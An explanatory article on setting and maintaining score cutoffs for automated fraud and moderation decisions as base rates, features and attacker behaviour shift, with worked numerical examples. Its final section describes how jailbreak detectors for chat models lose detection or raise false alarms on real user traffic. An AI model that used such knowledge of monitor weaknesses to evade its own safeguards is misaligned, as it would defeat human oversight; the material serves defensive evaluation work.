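# Keeping automatic-decision cutoffs sound when cases change and opponents adapt

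## How score cutoffs divide cases between machine and people

In automated risk scoring, a statistical model gives each incoming case a numerical score that should rise with the chance that the case is bad. A bad case may be a fraudulent card payment, a loan application that would end in default, a spam email or a social media post that breaks the platform's rules. The firm running the model sets cutoffs (also called thresholds) and handles a case differently depending on which side of a cutoff its score falls. Machines often settle most cases this way, without human review. The method works as long as new cases resemble the past cases the firm used to set its cutoffs.

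### Three bands

Two cutoffs divide the score scale into three bands. The machine approves cases in the approve band, at the low end, and refuses those in the block band, at the high end. These two are the automatic bands. Cases in the review band, between the cutoffs, go to people, who may phone the cardholder or read back through the account's history.

According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment processor scores each payment from 0 to 99 and by default treats 65 or more as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments by default and allows those scoring 65 to 74, which merchants on some plans can send to a review queue instead. American Express uses a single threshold, according to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit*. Its model estimates the probability of fraud, and if the estimate is above the threshold,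 the company declines the card and has the customer do the review, by texting to ask whether the purchase was theirs.

A firm normally attaches a limit on error to each automatic band, and that limit is the promise that comes with the cutoff. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, defines the two errors separately:

- approve error = the share of approved payments that are fraud, or P(fraud | score at or below the lower cutoff);
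- block error = the share of blocked payments that are good, or P(good | score at or above the upper cutoff).

In experiments, Deng limits approve error to 2% on two datasets and 0.1% on a third, and limits block error to 5% on all three. These limits are illustrative, and a real firm would pick its own.

Both error rates are averages over a whole band. An approve band with 0.1% fraud overall can include payments at its upper edge that are fraudulent 2% of the time, because most payments in the band have lower scores and are very safe. If a larger share of the band's payments score near the upper edge, the average gets worse even if the cutoff stays the same.

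### A standing example

An invented payment firm will serve as the example from here on. It handles 100,000 payments a day, and 1,000 of them are fraud. That share, 1%, is the base rate. On an ordinary day its two cutoffs divide the payments like this:

| | Approve band | Review band | Block band | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Good | 97,020 | 1,881 | 99 | 99,000 |
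| Total | 97,120 | 2,181 | 699 | 100,000 |
| Share that is fraud | 0.10% | 14% | 86% | 1% |

The machine decides 97.8% of the payments alone. About one approval in a thousand is fraud. The precision of the block band is 86%, meaning that 86% of the payments the machine blocks are fraud and about one blocked customer in seven is honest. The false positive rate is only 0.1%, because it divides the 99 honest customers who were blocked by all 99,000 good payments. A firm that quotes one of these measures while its customers experience the other is likely to cause confusion.

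The 1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. Card fraud in Europe is much rarer. It made up 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024 and about 0.015% of their number, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). A bank with so little fraud could keep a promise of "0.1% of approvals" by approving everything, so it would need a far tighter one. Fraud can be more common in research data. It made up 3.7% of the online payments that Deng used for testing.

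### Calibration

To keep a promise about a score band, a firm needs only to have counted past outcomes in that band. The score could be on any scale. Stripe warns merchants in its guide *Fraud scores explained* that a "high" score in one system may mean moderate risk in another.

Many firms, though, want to read the score as a probability, which requires it to be calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the usual definition: for every p, a share p of the cases to which the model assigns probability p should turn out to be positive. A firm can check this by gathering past payments with about the same score and counting the frauds. The table does this for two invented models.

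| Score | Frauds per 1,000 payments, calibrated model | Frauds per 1,000 payments, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 850 |

The overconfident model's scores lie too close to 0 and 1. A firm that approved payments scored 0.01 would expect 1% of them to be fraudulent, but 3% would be. If it blocked payments scored 0.90, it would expect 10% of them to be legitimate, but 30% would be.

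If scores are calibrated, a firm can estimate the fraud rate in a band before any outcome is known by averaging the scores in it. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. Roitman points out that a model that assigns every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no way to distinguish between cases. In the standing example, all 100,000 payments would score 0.01, so no cutoff could separate them.

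### A promise measured on the past

Whether a firm relies on calibrated scores or on a plain count, its evidence consists of old cases whose outcomes it has since learned. In one of Deng's worked records, Deng trained a scoring model on the earliest part of a set of online payments, froze it, and then went through the later payments in time order, simulating random checks on one in ten. On the first day of testing, the candidate approve band ran up to a score of 0.0373. The evidence for this band was 6,643 checked payments with an average age of 15 days, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraud. A statistical margin for chance raised that rate to 1.9%, just inside the 2% limit, so automatic approval was allowed. The evidence did not support automatic blocking, so there was none. Of the 2,777 payments the machine approved that day, 41 (1.5%) were fraud.

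The error stayed within its limit there because that day's payments were similar enough to those of the preceding weeks. Error can also stay within its limit on average but exceed it for stretches of time. Deng set cutoffs on an early period of Bitcoin transactions and did not change them afterward. Illicit transactions made up 1.99% of all later approvals, again within a 2% limit. But when the error was checked separately for each action at each time step, it exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the checks.

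### How new cases come to differ

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces the standard vocabulary for such differences to a 2009 treatment by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues and a 2012 taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. It starts from the joint probability of X, the features of a case (amount, shop, device, hour), and Y, its label, meaning the true outcome. One can split that probability in two ways:

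P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning, uses this equation to define label shift, covariate shift and concept drift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a gang buys a large batch of stolen card numbers and the share of fraud rises from 1% to 2%, with the new frauds looking just like the earlier ones. That alone changes how much fraud the approve and block bands contain. In the fraud data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the base rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% and then rose to 3.75% over successive windows. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found a larger drop in Bitcoin transactions, where the illicit share fell from about 14% to under 2% while the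 features as a whole hardly changed. The paper attributes this to label shift, which is plausible, but stable features overall don't prove that the few remaining illicit transactions looked the same as before.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not. The mix of payments changes, but the risk of each kind stays the same. The mix can change from a working day to a weekend. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) trained a classifier on face-to-face card payments in Belgium to tell one day's payments from another's, for every pair of days, and used its success to measure how much the days differed. Grouping the days by these differences reproduced the calendar almost exactly: working days, Saturdays, Sundays and school holidays. The test compares only features, so it doesn't show whether the risk of a given payment also changed. But even pure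 covariate shift can break a guarantee about the fraud rate in a score band. If a school holiday brings many payments from abroad, all correctly scored just under the lower cutoff, the fraud rate among approvals rises.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given the same features. European rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which makes it harder to pay with someone else's stolen details. The EBA (2025) finds that this still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that fraudsters are increasingly manipulating account holders into sending the money themselves. Because the customer's phone and login are genuine, a transfer with features that used to be reassuring is now sometimes a theft. By the EBA and ECB's figures, such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.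 Drift can also make a suspicious feature less suspicious. One input to card-fraud models of the kind American Express uses, Tech Brew reports, is whether the customer has visited the shop in the past six months. In the spring of 2020, large numbers of honest people suddenly began using supermarkets they had never visited, so an unfamiliar shop became a weaker sign of fraud.

Deliberate adaptation can cause any of the shifts just described. For example, someone who notices that orders of $500 get held up and orders of $450 do not might start placing orders of $450. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), which describes a system in use at Amazon, reports that people intent on fraud "poke" around a system looking for holes (later sections call this probing), and that fraudulent orders then tend to gather just below the cutoff at which Amazon would investigate. The paper illustrates this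 with a sketch and gives no counts, so it is better evidence that practitioners expect the behaviour than of how common it is.

In practice, these changes often happen together. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, note that cardholders' habits change with the seasons while fraudsters drop old tactics and take up new ones. A firm may not be able to tell how much each change contributed to a bad month.

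### Why nobody notices

Suppose fraudsters get another 100 frauds a day into the running example's approve band. Fraud among approvals doubles to 0.2%, but reviewers still see 2,181 payments, 300 of them fraudulent. Approvals rise from 97,120 to 97,220, which is far too little to stand out from ordinary daily variation. Nobody routinely checks approved payments, because the band was meant to spare people that work.

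A firm has to learn about its errors from labels, which arrive slowly. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), who worked with the payment company Worldline, describe in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* how payments get labelled. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and some other labels come from cardholders who dispute a payment. The rest stay unlabelled for a set time, perhaps a month, after which the firm counts every undisputed payment as genuine. A fraud that the cardholder never spots is therefore recorded as a good payment, so the measured approve error is too low.

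*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a real card system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. Some feedback therefore arrives early, but these figures include frauds that investigators were already pursuing. Fraud in payments that the machine approved probably takes longer to find, because finding it depends on a cardholder reading a statement. Cardholders report some frauds only weeks later. Under the rules that Adyen's *dispute timeframes* sets out for merchants, they generally have 120 days from the transaction to dispute it, and 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases.

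The block band has a worse problem, because a blocked payment never goes through and so can't be disputed. The firm doesn't find out whether it was fraud unless the customer complains. Sometimes customers do. In October 2019, American Express had to work out why its cards were being declined at a popular American music festival. To avoid relying on complaints alone, Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments so that it can measure how well its models perform.

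Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and classifies shifts by how visible they are to a firm during that period. Covariate shift is visible in the features, label shift is partly visible, and concept drift is invisible if the features keep their usual pattern, which a careful fraudster has an incentive to preserve.

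Deng gives a short proof of the same difficulty. Today's approved payments have no labels yet, so they could all be good or all be fraud, and the scores, features and labels from earlier weeks would be identical in either case. Any calculation based on that information must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a limit on today's error. A guarantee needs an added assumption about how fast the error can change, and it depends more on that assumption as the evidence gets older. Deng calculates the average age of the evidence as the label delay plus about half the period over which the firm pools its cases. With a 30-day delay and 30 days of pooled cases, a firm checking its approve band today is looking at payments that are on average about 45 days old.

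## Working out what a change in the base rate does to a fixed cutoff

Label shift is the only kind of change whose effect on a cutoff a firm can work out by calculation alone. Frauds and good payments each look as they did before, so the share of each that scores above the cutoff stays the same. A firm that knows those two shares can calculate how any new base rate affects its bands, without waiting weeks for disputes to come in.

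### Precision at three base rates

For the block band, the two shares are the detection rate d (the share of all frauds that the machine blocks) and the false positive rate f. Call the base rate π. Blocked frauds then make up πd of all payments, and blocked good payments make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the frauds' part of the total:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the standing example, the machine blocks 600 of 1,000 frauds and 99 of 99,000 good payments, so d is 60% and f is 0.1%. The approve band lets through 10% of frauds and 98% of good payments. These four shares stay fixed across the columns below, and only π changes.

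| Per 100,000 payments | 0.2% fraud | 1% fraud | 3% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked: frauds / good | 120 / 100 | 600 / 99 | 1,800 / 97 |
| Precision of the block band | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Approved: frauds / good | 20 / 97,804 | 100 / 97,020 | 300 / 95,060 |
| Fraud among approvals | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| Sent to review | 1,956 | 2,181 | 2,743 |
| Fraud among reviewed payments | 3% | 14% | 33% |

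When the base rate falls to 0.2%, nearly half the customers the machine blocks are honest. When it rises to 3%, fraud among approvals triples, but blocks also become more precise, so a firm that watched only block precision would mistake the 3% month for a good one.

The number of honest customers blocked hardly moves, from 100 a day to 97, but the firm stops less fraud for each one it blocks. Whether a drop to 55% is a problem depends on what the firm promised. It has broken its promise if it said at least 85% of blocks would be right, but not if it said it would turn away no more than one honest customer in a thousand.

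The review band changes too. At 3%, the reviewers get a quarter more cases and three times as many frauds. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, tested higher fraud rates with every setting frozen. A policy of blocking above a threshold lost about 12% of the victims' money both at the normal fraud rate and at twice that rate. At five times the normal rate, the fixed alert budgets and the team of six analysts were no longer enough, and losses under the various policies rose to between 37% and 59%. The simulation did not test whether a larger team would have coped.

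Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the formula on real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They ran one detector, which flags sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future, over three lists of dates on which an official announcement might have come out. Real announcement dates made up 100% of the first list, 82% of the second and 10.5% of the third. Using official calendars to count the false alarms, they found that precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. The formula gave 17.7% for the third list, while assuming the average precision of the first two lists would have given 95.5%.

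However, that calculation used the detection rate measured on each list, which was 90% on the list of certain announcements and about 66% on the sparse one. With 90%, the formula would have given roughly 23% for the sparse list, which is noticeably inaccurate but far closer than 95.5%.

In content moderation, bad cases are often so rare that a block band barely works. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applied the formula to detectors of AI-generated images, assuming that 1% of images in a general stream are synthetic. One detector would have a precision of 57%, while an ensemble with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high would have a precision of 13%.

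Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No cutoff on any model they tried caught most of the hateful tweets without also catching many others. About half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. At that base rate, roughly one in 22 tweets above a cutoff set there would be hateful, which is far too imprecise for automatic removal but good enough for deciding what moderators should read first.

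### Correcting the score

If the firm knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores themselves. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a payment is fraud divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment with a given score is fraud are the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the payment) multiplied by how much more often frauds get that score than good payments do. Label shift leaves the multiplier alone and changes only the prior odds, so

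new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

When 1% of payments were fraud, a payment with a calibrated score of 0.90 had a 90% chance of being fraud. If the fraud rate falls to 0.2%, the prior odds fall from 1/99 (0.0101) to 2/998 (0.0020), a ratio of 0.198. Multiplying the payment's old odds of 9 by this ratio gives new odds of 1.79, so its chance of being fraud is now 1.79 / 2.79, or 64%.

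| Score set at 1% fraud | Probability at 0.2% fraud | Probability at 3% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.997 |

Applying the same rule in reverse gives the new cutoff. For a payment at the cutoff to again have a 0.90 probability of being fraud, its old odds must be 9 / 0.198, or about 45, which is a score of 0.98. At 3% fraud, the firm could lower its upper cutoff to about 0.75, and a lower cutoff of 0.01 would have to drop to about 0.003. The correction never changes the order of the payments, so the firm can get the same decisions either by correcting every score and keeping the cutoffs or by keeping the scores and moving the cutoffs.

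On a log-odds scale, the whole correction is to add one constant, here −1.6, to every score. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which deals with medical triage, finds the constant from a small labelled pilot sample by choosing the value that makes the average corrected score equal the share of bad cases in the pilot. This method requires known outcomes, which take two years to arrive for some medical events.

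The correction also carries over any existing miscalibration. In the earlier table, 70% of the payments that the overconfident model scored 0.90 were fraud. After the base rate falls to 0.2%, 32% of payments with that score are fraud, but the correction gives 64%.

*Turning the Tables* (2022) describes a dataset of applications to open an account at a large consumer bank, in which the monthly share of fraud varied between 0.85% and 1.5% over eight months. With the standing example's cutoffs, fraud among approvals would vary between 0.09% and 0.16%. A firm could tolerate that if it had left some slack in its limit.

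The base rate of spam moved much more. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, used the counts of spam and legitimate mail that Kristian Eide had recorded in his own inbox during a one-month trial of filters. The daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%, a 19-fold difference in odds. If a filter's scores were calibrated for the 90% day, a message scored 0.99 on the 32% day would be spam with probability 0.84. About one in six messages deleted at that score would be legitimate.

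Fawcett also estimated a weekly share for 2002, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. That series is partly artificial because it compares one man's spam archive with another man's saved mail. But Fawcett gives a good reason to expect such swings. Spammers and people who send ordinary mail have little to do with each other, so there is no reason for the two volumes to rise and fall together. Fawcett concludes that "no fixed prior will be correct" and suggests tracking the base rate with a running average that gives recent days more weight.

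Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) later tested the correction on medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks on 30 classification tasks, then tested them on data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error grew with the size of the shift, and cutoffs tuned on balanced development data did not carry over. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number, could not repair this because it changes a model's overall confidence but cannot shift its predictions toward one class. When the researchers supplied the new class shares, the loss from wrong decisions fell by 25% on average. They mostly used the true shares, but got similar results after adding some random error.

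### Estimating the new base rate without labels

Today's payments have no labels, so a payment firm doesn't know today's base rate. Under label shift, it can estimate that rate from today's scores.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with a pneumonia detector. A clinic trains the detector on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the detector flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the detector misses some sick patients and flags some healthy ones. But if the clinic knows how often the detector makes each error, it can calculate the disease rate that would result in 5% of patients being flagged.

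With two classes this takes one line. The share of payments that the machine blocks, b, consists of frauds and good payments: b = πd + (1 − π)f. Rearranged,

π = (b − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the example firm's machine blocks 220 of today's 100,000 payments. Then π is (0.0022 − 0.0010) / (0.600 − 0.001), or 0.2%. With more classes, the firm records how often the model gives each answer for each true class (the confusion matrix) and solves a set of such equations. The method uses only counts, so the scores need not be calibrated. It needs labelled past cases from every class in the new data. The model's answers must also differ between the classes, because the formula would divide by zero if d equalled f.

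The fraud estimate is very sensitive to f, the false positive rate, because the firm has to subtract the good payments from the 220 blocked ones. If f has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, the machine blocks about 320 payments and the estimate is 0.37%, nearly double the true rate. If the machine blocks only 90 payments, the estimate is negative. Lipton and colleagues got negative estimates with rare classes and set them to zero.

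An older method uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the labels. The steps are:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
2. With the odds correction, convert every new payment's score to the probability it would have if the guess were right.
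3. Average those probabilities. The average is the next guess.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the guess no longer moves.

In this run of the standing example, each payment's score is its band's old fraud rate (0.001, 0.138 or 0.858), and the day's true base rate is 0.2%. The guesses go 1%, 0.56%, 0.38%, 0.30%, 0.26%, 0.24% and so on, and settle at 0.20%. The second guess, 0.56%, is the average of the raw scores. It is too high because those scores are based on the old 1% base rate, so averaging scores to estimate a fraud rate works only while the base rate stays the same. Each further round removes part of the old rate's influence.

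Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. Correcting did slight harm when the class shares had not changed, so they recommend it only if a statistical test finds a real difference. These results are encouraging, but an error of about five percentage points is too large for a firm that has to tell 0.2% from 1%.

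Later work found that EM's advantage depends on calibration. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that maximum-likelihood estimation, which EM carries out, does worse than the confusion matrix when applied to a model's outputs without calibrating them first. This makes sense because EM, unlike the confusion matrix, treats the scores as true probabilities.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) report similar evidence in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over whatever options the customer lists, on five labelled datasets resampled to change only the class shares. On the hate-speech moderation data, EM alone lowered the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labelled examples before running EM lowered it to 0.071.

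Most of the error existed before any shift. Jev was right on 67% of the posts where its confidence was at least 0.9. EM also can't correct a case where the model gives the right answer a probability of exactly zero, as Jev sometimes did, because zero times any ratio is still zero.

Iqbal and colleagues also found that moderate shifts had little effect on how a fixed confidence cutoff performed. On financial news, the error rate among the cases Jev accepted rose from 20.5% to 20.9%. But this is an average over 200 simulated shifts, and shifts that lower the error rate can offset shifts that raise it. A firm whose base rate moves in one direction could still see a higher error rate in a given month.

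### When the bad cases look different

Both methods assume that today's frauds score the way earlier frauds did. If that is wrong, the methods can fail without warning, and the correction then moves the cutoffs in the wrong direction.

Suppose the base rate in the standing example stays at 1%, but fraudsters learn to disguise half of their payments that the machine would have blocked, and these 300 now land in the approve band. The machine blocks 399 payments instead of 699. The confusion-matrix formula turns this into a base rate of 0.5%, and EM gives almost the same figure because it responds to the same shortage of high scores. The firm concludes that fraud has halved and corrects its scores downward, which widens the approve band even though fraud among approvals has already quadrupled to 0.41%.

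Lipton and colleagues propose a check on the assumption. The firm reweights its old labelled cases to match the estimated new class shares, then tests whether their features resemble those of the new cases. This should work well when the classes are similar in size. In fraud detection, good payments would dominate the comparison, so the firm could easily miss 300 frauds disguised as good payments among 100,000 payments.

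It seems wiser to treat a change in the base rate as one of several possible explanations for a cutoff's errors. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* does this for loans by testing whether a change in the default rate alone could account for the errors in a later period. The test needs that period's actual defaults, so it can explain a bad year only after the fact.

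Evidence from live fraud and moderation systems is scarce. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports no known earlier work that applied quantification, the estimation of class shares in unlabelled data, to monitoring online content. It adds that researchers have tested most quantification methods under label shift and paid far less attention to other shifts. A firm can still use a label-free estimate as an early sign of change, but it should check some fresh labels before loosening a cutoff based on that estimate.

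### When attackers give up

The base rate can also fall because the cutoff is working. Yeh, Lee and Pan describe such a case at Persona, an identity-verification company, in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. A new model for catching stolen identity documents did very well in offline tests. Within hours of its launch, fraudsters noticed that their attacks were failing and stopped sending them. With few attacks left to catch, the model's measured precision dropped sharply, so the company took it out of service, and the fraudsters came back.

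Yeh and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures in an interactive version of the paper. On the first day, the model catches 950 attacks and wrongly rejects 50 honest users, for a precision of 95%. As attackers leave, it catches fewer attacks but still wrongly rejects 50 honest users a day. Once it catches fewer than 50 attacks a day, precision is below 50%, though the model is the same and honest users are no worse off. The paper gives no counts from the real episode, but the way precision is calculated means it falls whenever attackers leave and honest users carry on as before.

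Their remedy is to judge the model on numbers that don't depend on how many attackers show up. They fix the share of all users whom the model may wrongly reject, such as 0.1%, and set the cutoff there. In the standing example, a limit of 0.1% would hold at all three base rates. To see whether the model still catches fraud, they run it on a stored collection of known attacks, sorted by type, including attacks that nobody is currently attempting. The collection contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, so a good result can't show that the model would catch a new one.

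If the machine blocks far fewer frauds this week than last, the fraudsters may have gone away, or they may have found a way into the approve band. The firm can tell which only by checking the outcomes of the payments it approved.

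## Telling whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

A firm can correct its scores with arithmetic if frauds become rarer or more common but look the same as before. This doesn't work if frauds start to look different, and the change may not be visible in the scores, because a model often gives very low or very high scores to kinds of payment missing from its training data.

### Why unfamiliar cases get confident scores

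A score depends on which side of an old boundary a payment falls and how far it is from that boundary, not on how many similar payments were in the training data. For example, an invented model might use only the age of the account and set the log-odds of fraud at 2 minus the age in years. A two-year-old account gets log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance of fraud, and a seven-year-old account gets −5, or 0.7%. Even if the training data included no account older than eight years, the formula gives a twelve-year-old account a 0.005% chance of fraud, far lower than any figure it gave in training. If a gang buys dormant twelve-year-old accounts, its payments will fall well inside the approve band.

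Decision trees, which many fraud models use, would give the twelve-year-old account the same score as the oldest accounts in the training data. That score is less extreme but just as unfounded. A neural network first computes its own features, then applies a formula much like the one above. Training favours features that separate fraud from good payments, so the network may not keep a feature that only marks a payment as unusual.

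*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for this problem. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), it showed that calibration gets worse when the data shift, even where the model keeps some of its accuracy.

### Wrong probabilities or wrong order

A model can fail on new cases in two ways. Its probabilities may be wrong even though it still ranks the cases correctly, and this is easy to repair. Or its ranking may have got worse, which is harder to repair.

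Suppose the example firm checks 4,000 payments for gift cards, a risky product, and finds that 860 are fraudulent. It sorts the payments by score into four groups of 1,000. The firm has promised to keep fraud among approvals at or below 3%, and it approves everything that scores 0.05 or less. The table gives each group's score and number of fraudulent payments at the start and after two different changes.

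| Group of 1,000 | At the start | Scores too low | Order partly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.01: 10 frauds | 0.002: 10 frauds | 0.01: 60 frauds |
| Second | 0.05: 50 frauds | 0.01: 50 frauds | 0.05: 150 frauds |
| Third | 0.20: 200 frauds | 0.05: 200 frauds | 0.20: 250 frauds |
| Highest scores | 0.60: 600 frauds | 0.24: 600 frauds | 0.60: 400 frauds |

At the start, the firm approves the first two groups. They contain 60 frauds among 2,000 payments, which is exactly 3%.

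In the "scores too low" column, the third group falls below the cutoff, and fraud among approvals rises to 8.7%. But the scores still rank the payments correctly, so the firm can lower its cutoff to 0.01, approve the same 2,000 payments as before and bring fraud among approvals back to 3%.

In the last column, fraudsters have learned to imitate good customers. The scores haven't changed, and their average still equals the overall fraud rate of 21.5%, so checking the average wouldn't reveal the problem. But 10.5% of approvals are now fraud, and even if the firm approved only the lowest-scoring group, 6% would be. Recalibration would correct the scores of 0.01 to 0.06 and those of 0.05 to 0.15, and the firm could then see that no group is safe enough to approve.

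A reliability diagram plots the scores on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that turned out to be bad on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and both changes move them off it. When the scores are too low, every point lies above the diagonal. When the order is partly lost, the points form a flatter line, because the fraud rate rises only from 6% to 40% while the scores rise from 1% to 60%. However, a flat line doesn't prove that the order is worse, since a model that ranks well but gives overly extreme scores also produces one. The size of the error doesn't show whether the order is worse either, since the average gap between score and fraud rate is 0.14 in the case that the firm can repair and 0.10 in the one it can't.

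A risk-coverage curve does distinguish them. The firm sorts the payments by score and, for each cutoff, plots the share it would approve (coverage) against the share of those approvals that are fraudulent (risk).

| Share approved | At the start | Scores too low | Order partly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 10.5% |
| 75% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

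Scores that are too low don't move the curve as long as the payments stay in the same order. The curve rises when that order gets worse, and recalibration can't lower it because it changes the scores without reordering the payments.

The curve also rises if fraud becomes more common. To rule that out, a firm can calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen good payment. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on how common fraud is. Here it is 0.86 at the start, still 0.86 when the scores are too low, and 0.71 when the ranking is partly lost. All these checks need true outcomes from every score group, including payments the machine approved.

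*VX-One* (2026), a study of network security alerts, shows that a model can rank cases well while giving them wrong probabilities. On a day with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic, the AUROC, a measure of ranking, was 0.99, but the calibration error was 0.127. Refitting the probabilities on that day's labels cut the error to 0.029. A live system wouldn't have had those labels in time, so 0.029 is the best recalibration could have done.

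### New kinds within a known category

New frauds are often variations on an old type. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a similar situation with images. They trained networks to recognize broad categories from some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on subtypes left out of training. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then have to classify a ship. They compared the networks' accuracy with their confidence, which is the probability a network gives to its chosen answer.

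On three image benchmarks, accuracy was 29 to 40 percentage points lower on the new subtypes than on familiar ones. On a fourth, which covers thousands of plant and animal species, it was 7 to 13 points lower. Across all four, confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On a set of 25 categories, ResNet-50, a standard network, was 91% accurate on familiar subtypes and 61% accurate on new ones, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

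Su and colleagues then blurred or otherwise damaged familiar images until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. Its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images, but by 9.9 points on the new subtypes. So a model may stay fairly sure when its input is clean but new, even if it becomes less sure when the input is visibly degraded. A new scam with tidy, complete payment data seems closer to the new subtypes than to the damaged images.

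The networks had both problems. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's overall confidence with one number. On the set of 25 categories, tuning it on familiar subtypes reduced ResNet-50's calibration error on new ones only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Tuning it on the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but that requires knowing which images are new. The models' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on the first three benchmarks. A model with such a drop would let through far more errors if it still decided the same share of cases alone.

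Variety in the training data helped. Predictions stayed well calibrated on new subtypes in categories with many familiar ones, such as dogs with 117, and became most overconfident in sparsely covered categories. Raising the number of subtypes per category from one to four, while keeping the number of images the same, narrowed the calibration gap between familiar and new subtypes from 31 to 23 points. This suggests that a firm should train on frauds from many schemes rather than on many examples of a few. But Su and colleagues tested only images, and they say nobody has yet tested whether the same overconfidence arises in language models or models of tabular data, such as payment records.

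### Jailbreak detectors on real chat traffic

A detector can also fail because the harmless cases differ from those used to set its cutoff. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chat model's safety rules. They set each cutoff to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied the cutoffs to harmless prompts typed by real users.

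One detector, run on four chat models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. With only 200 prompts used to set the cutoff, chance alone could have raised the rate to as much as about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had rates above 5%.

Resetting the first detector's cutoffs on real prompts brought its false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate across twelve types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on one chat model and from 93.3% to 74.2% on another. Attack scores evidently overlapped more with the scores of real harmless prompts than with those of the curated prompts, so a firm running such a detector could have restored either the promised false positive rate or the promised detection rate, but not both.

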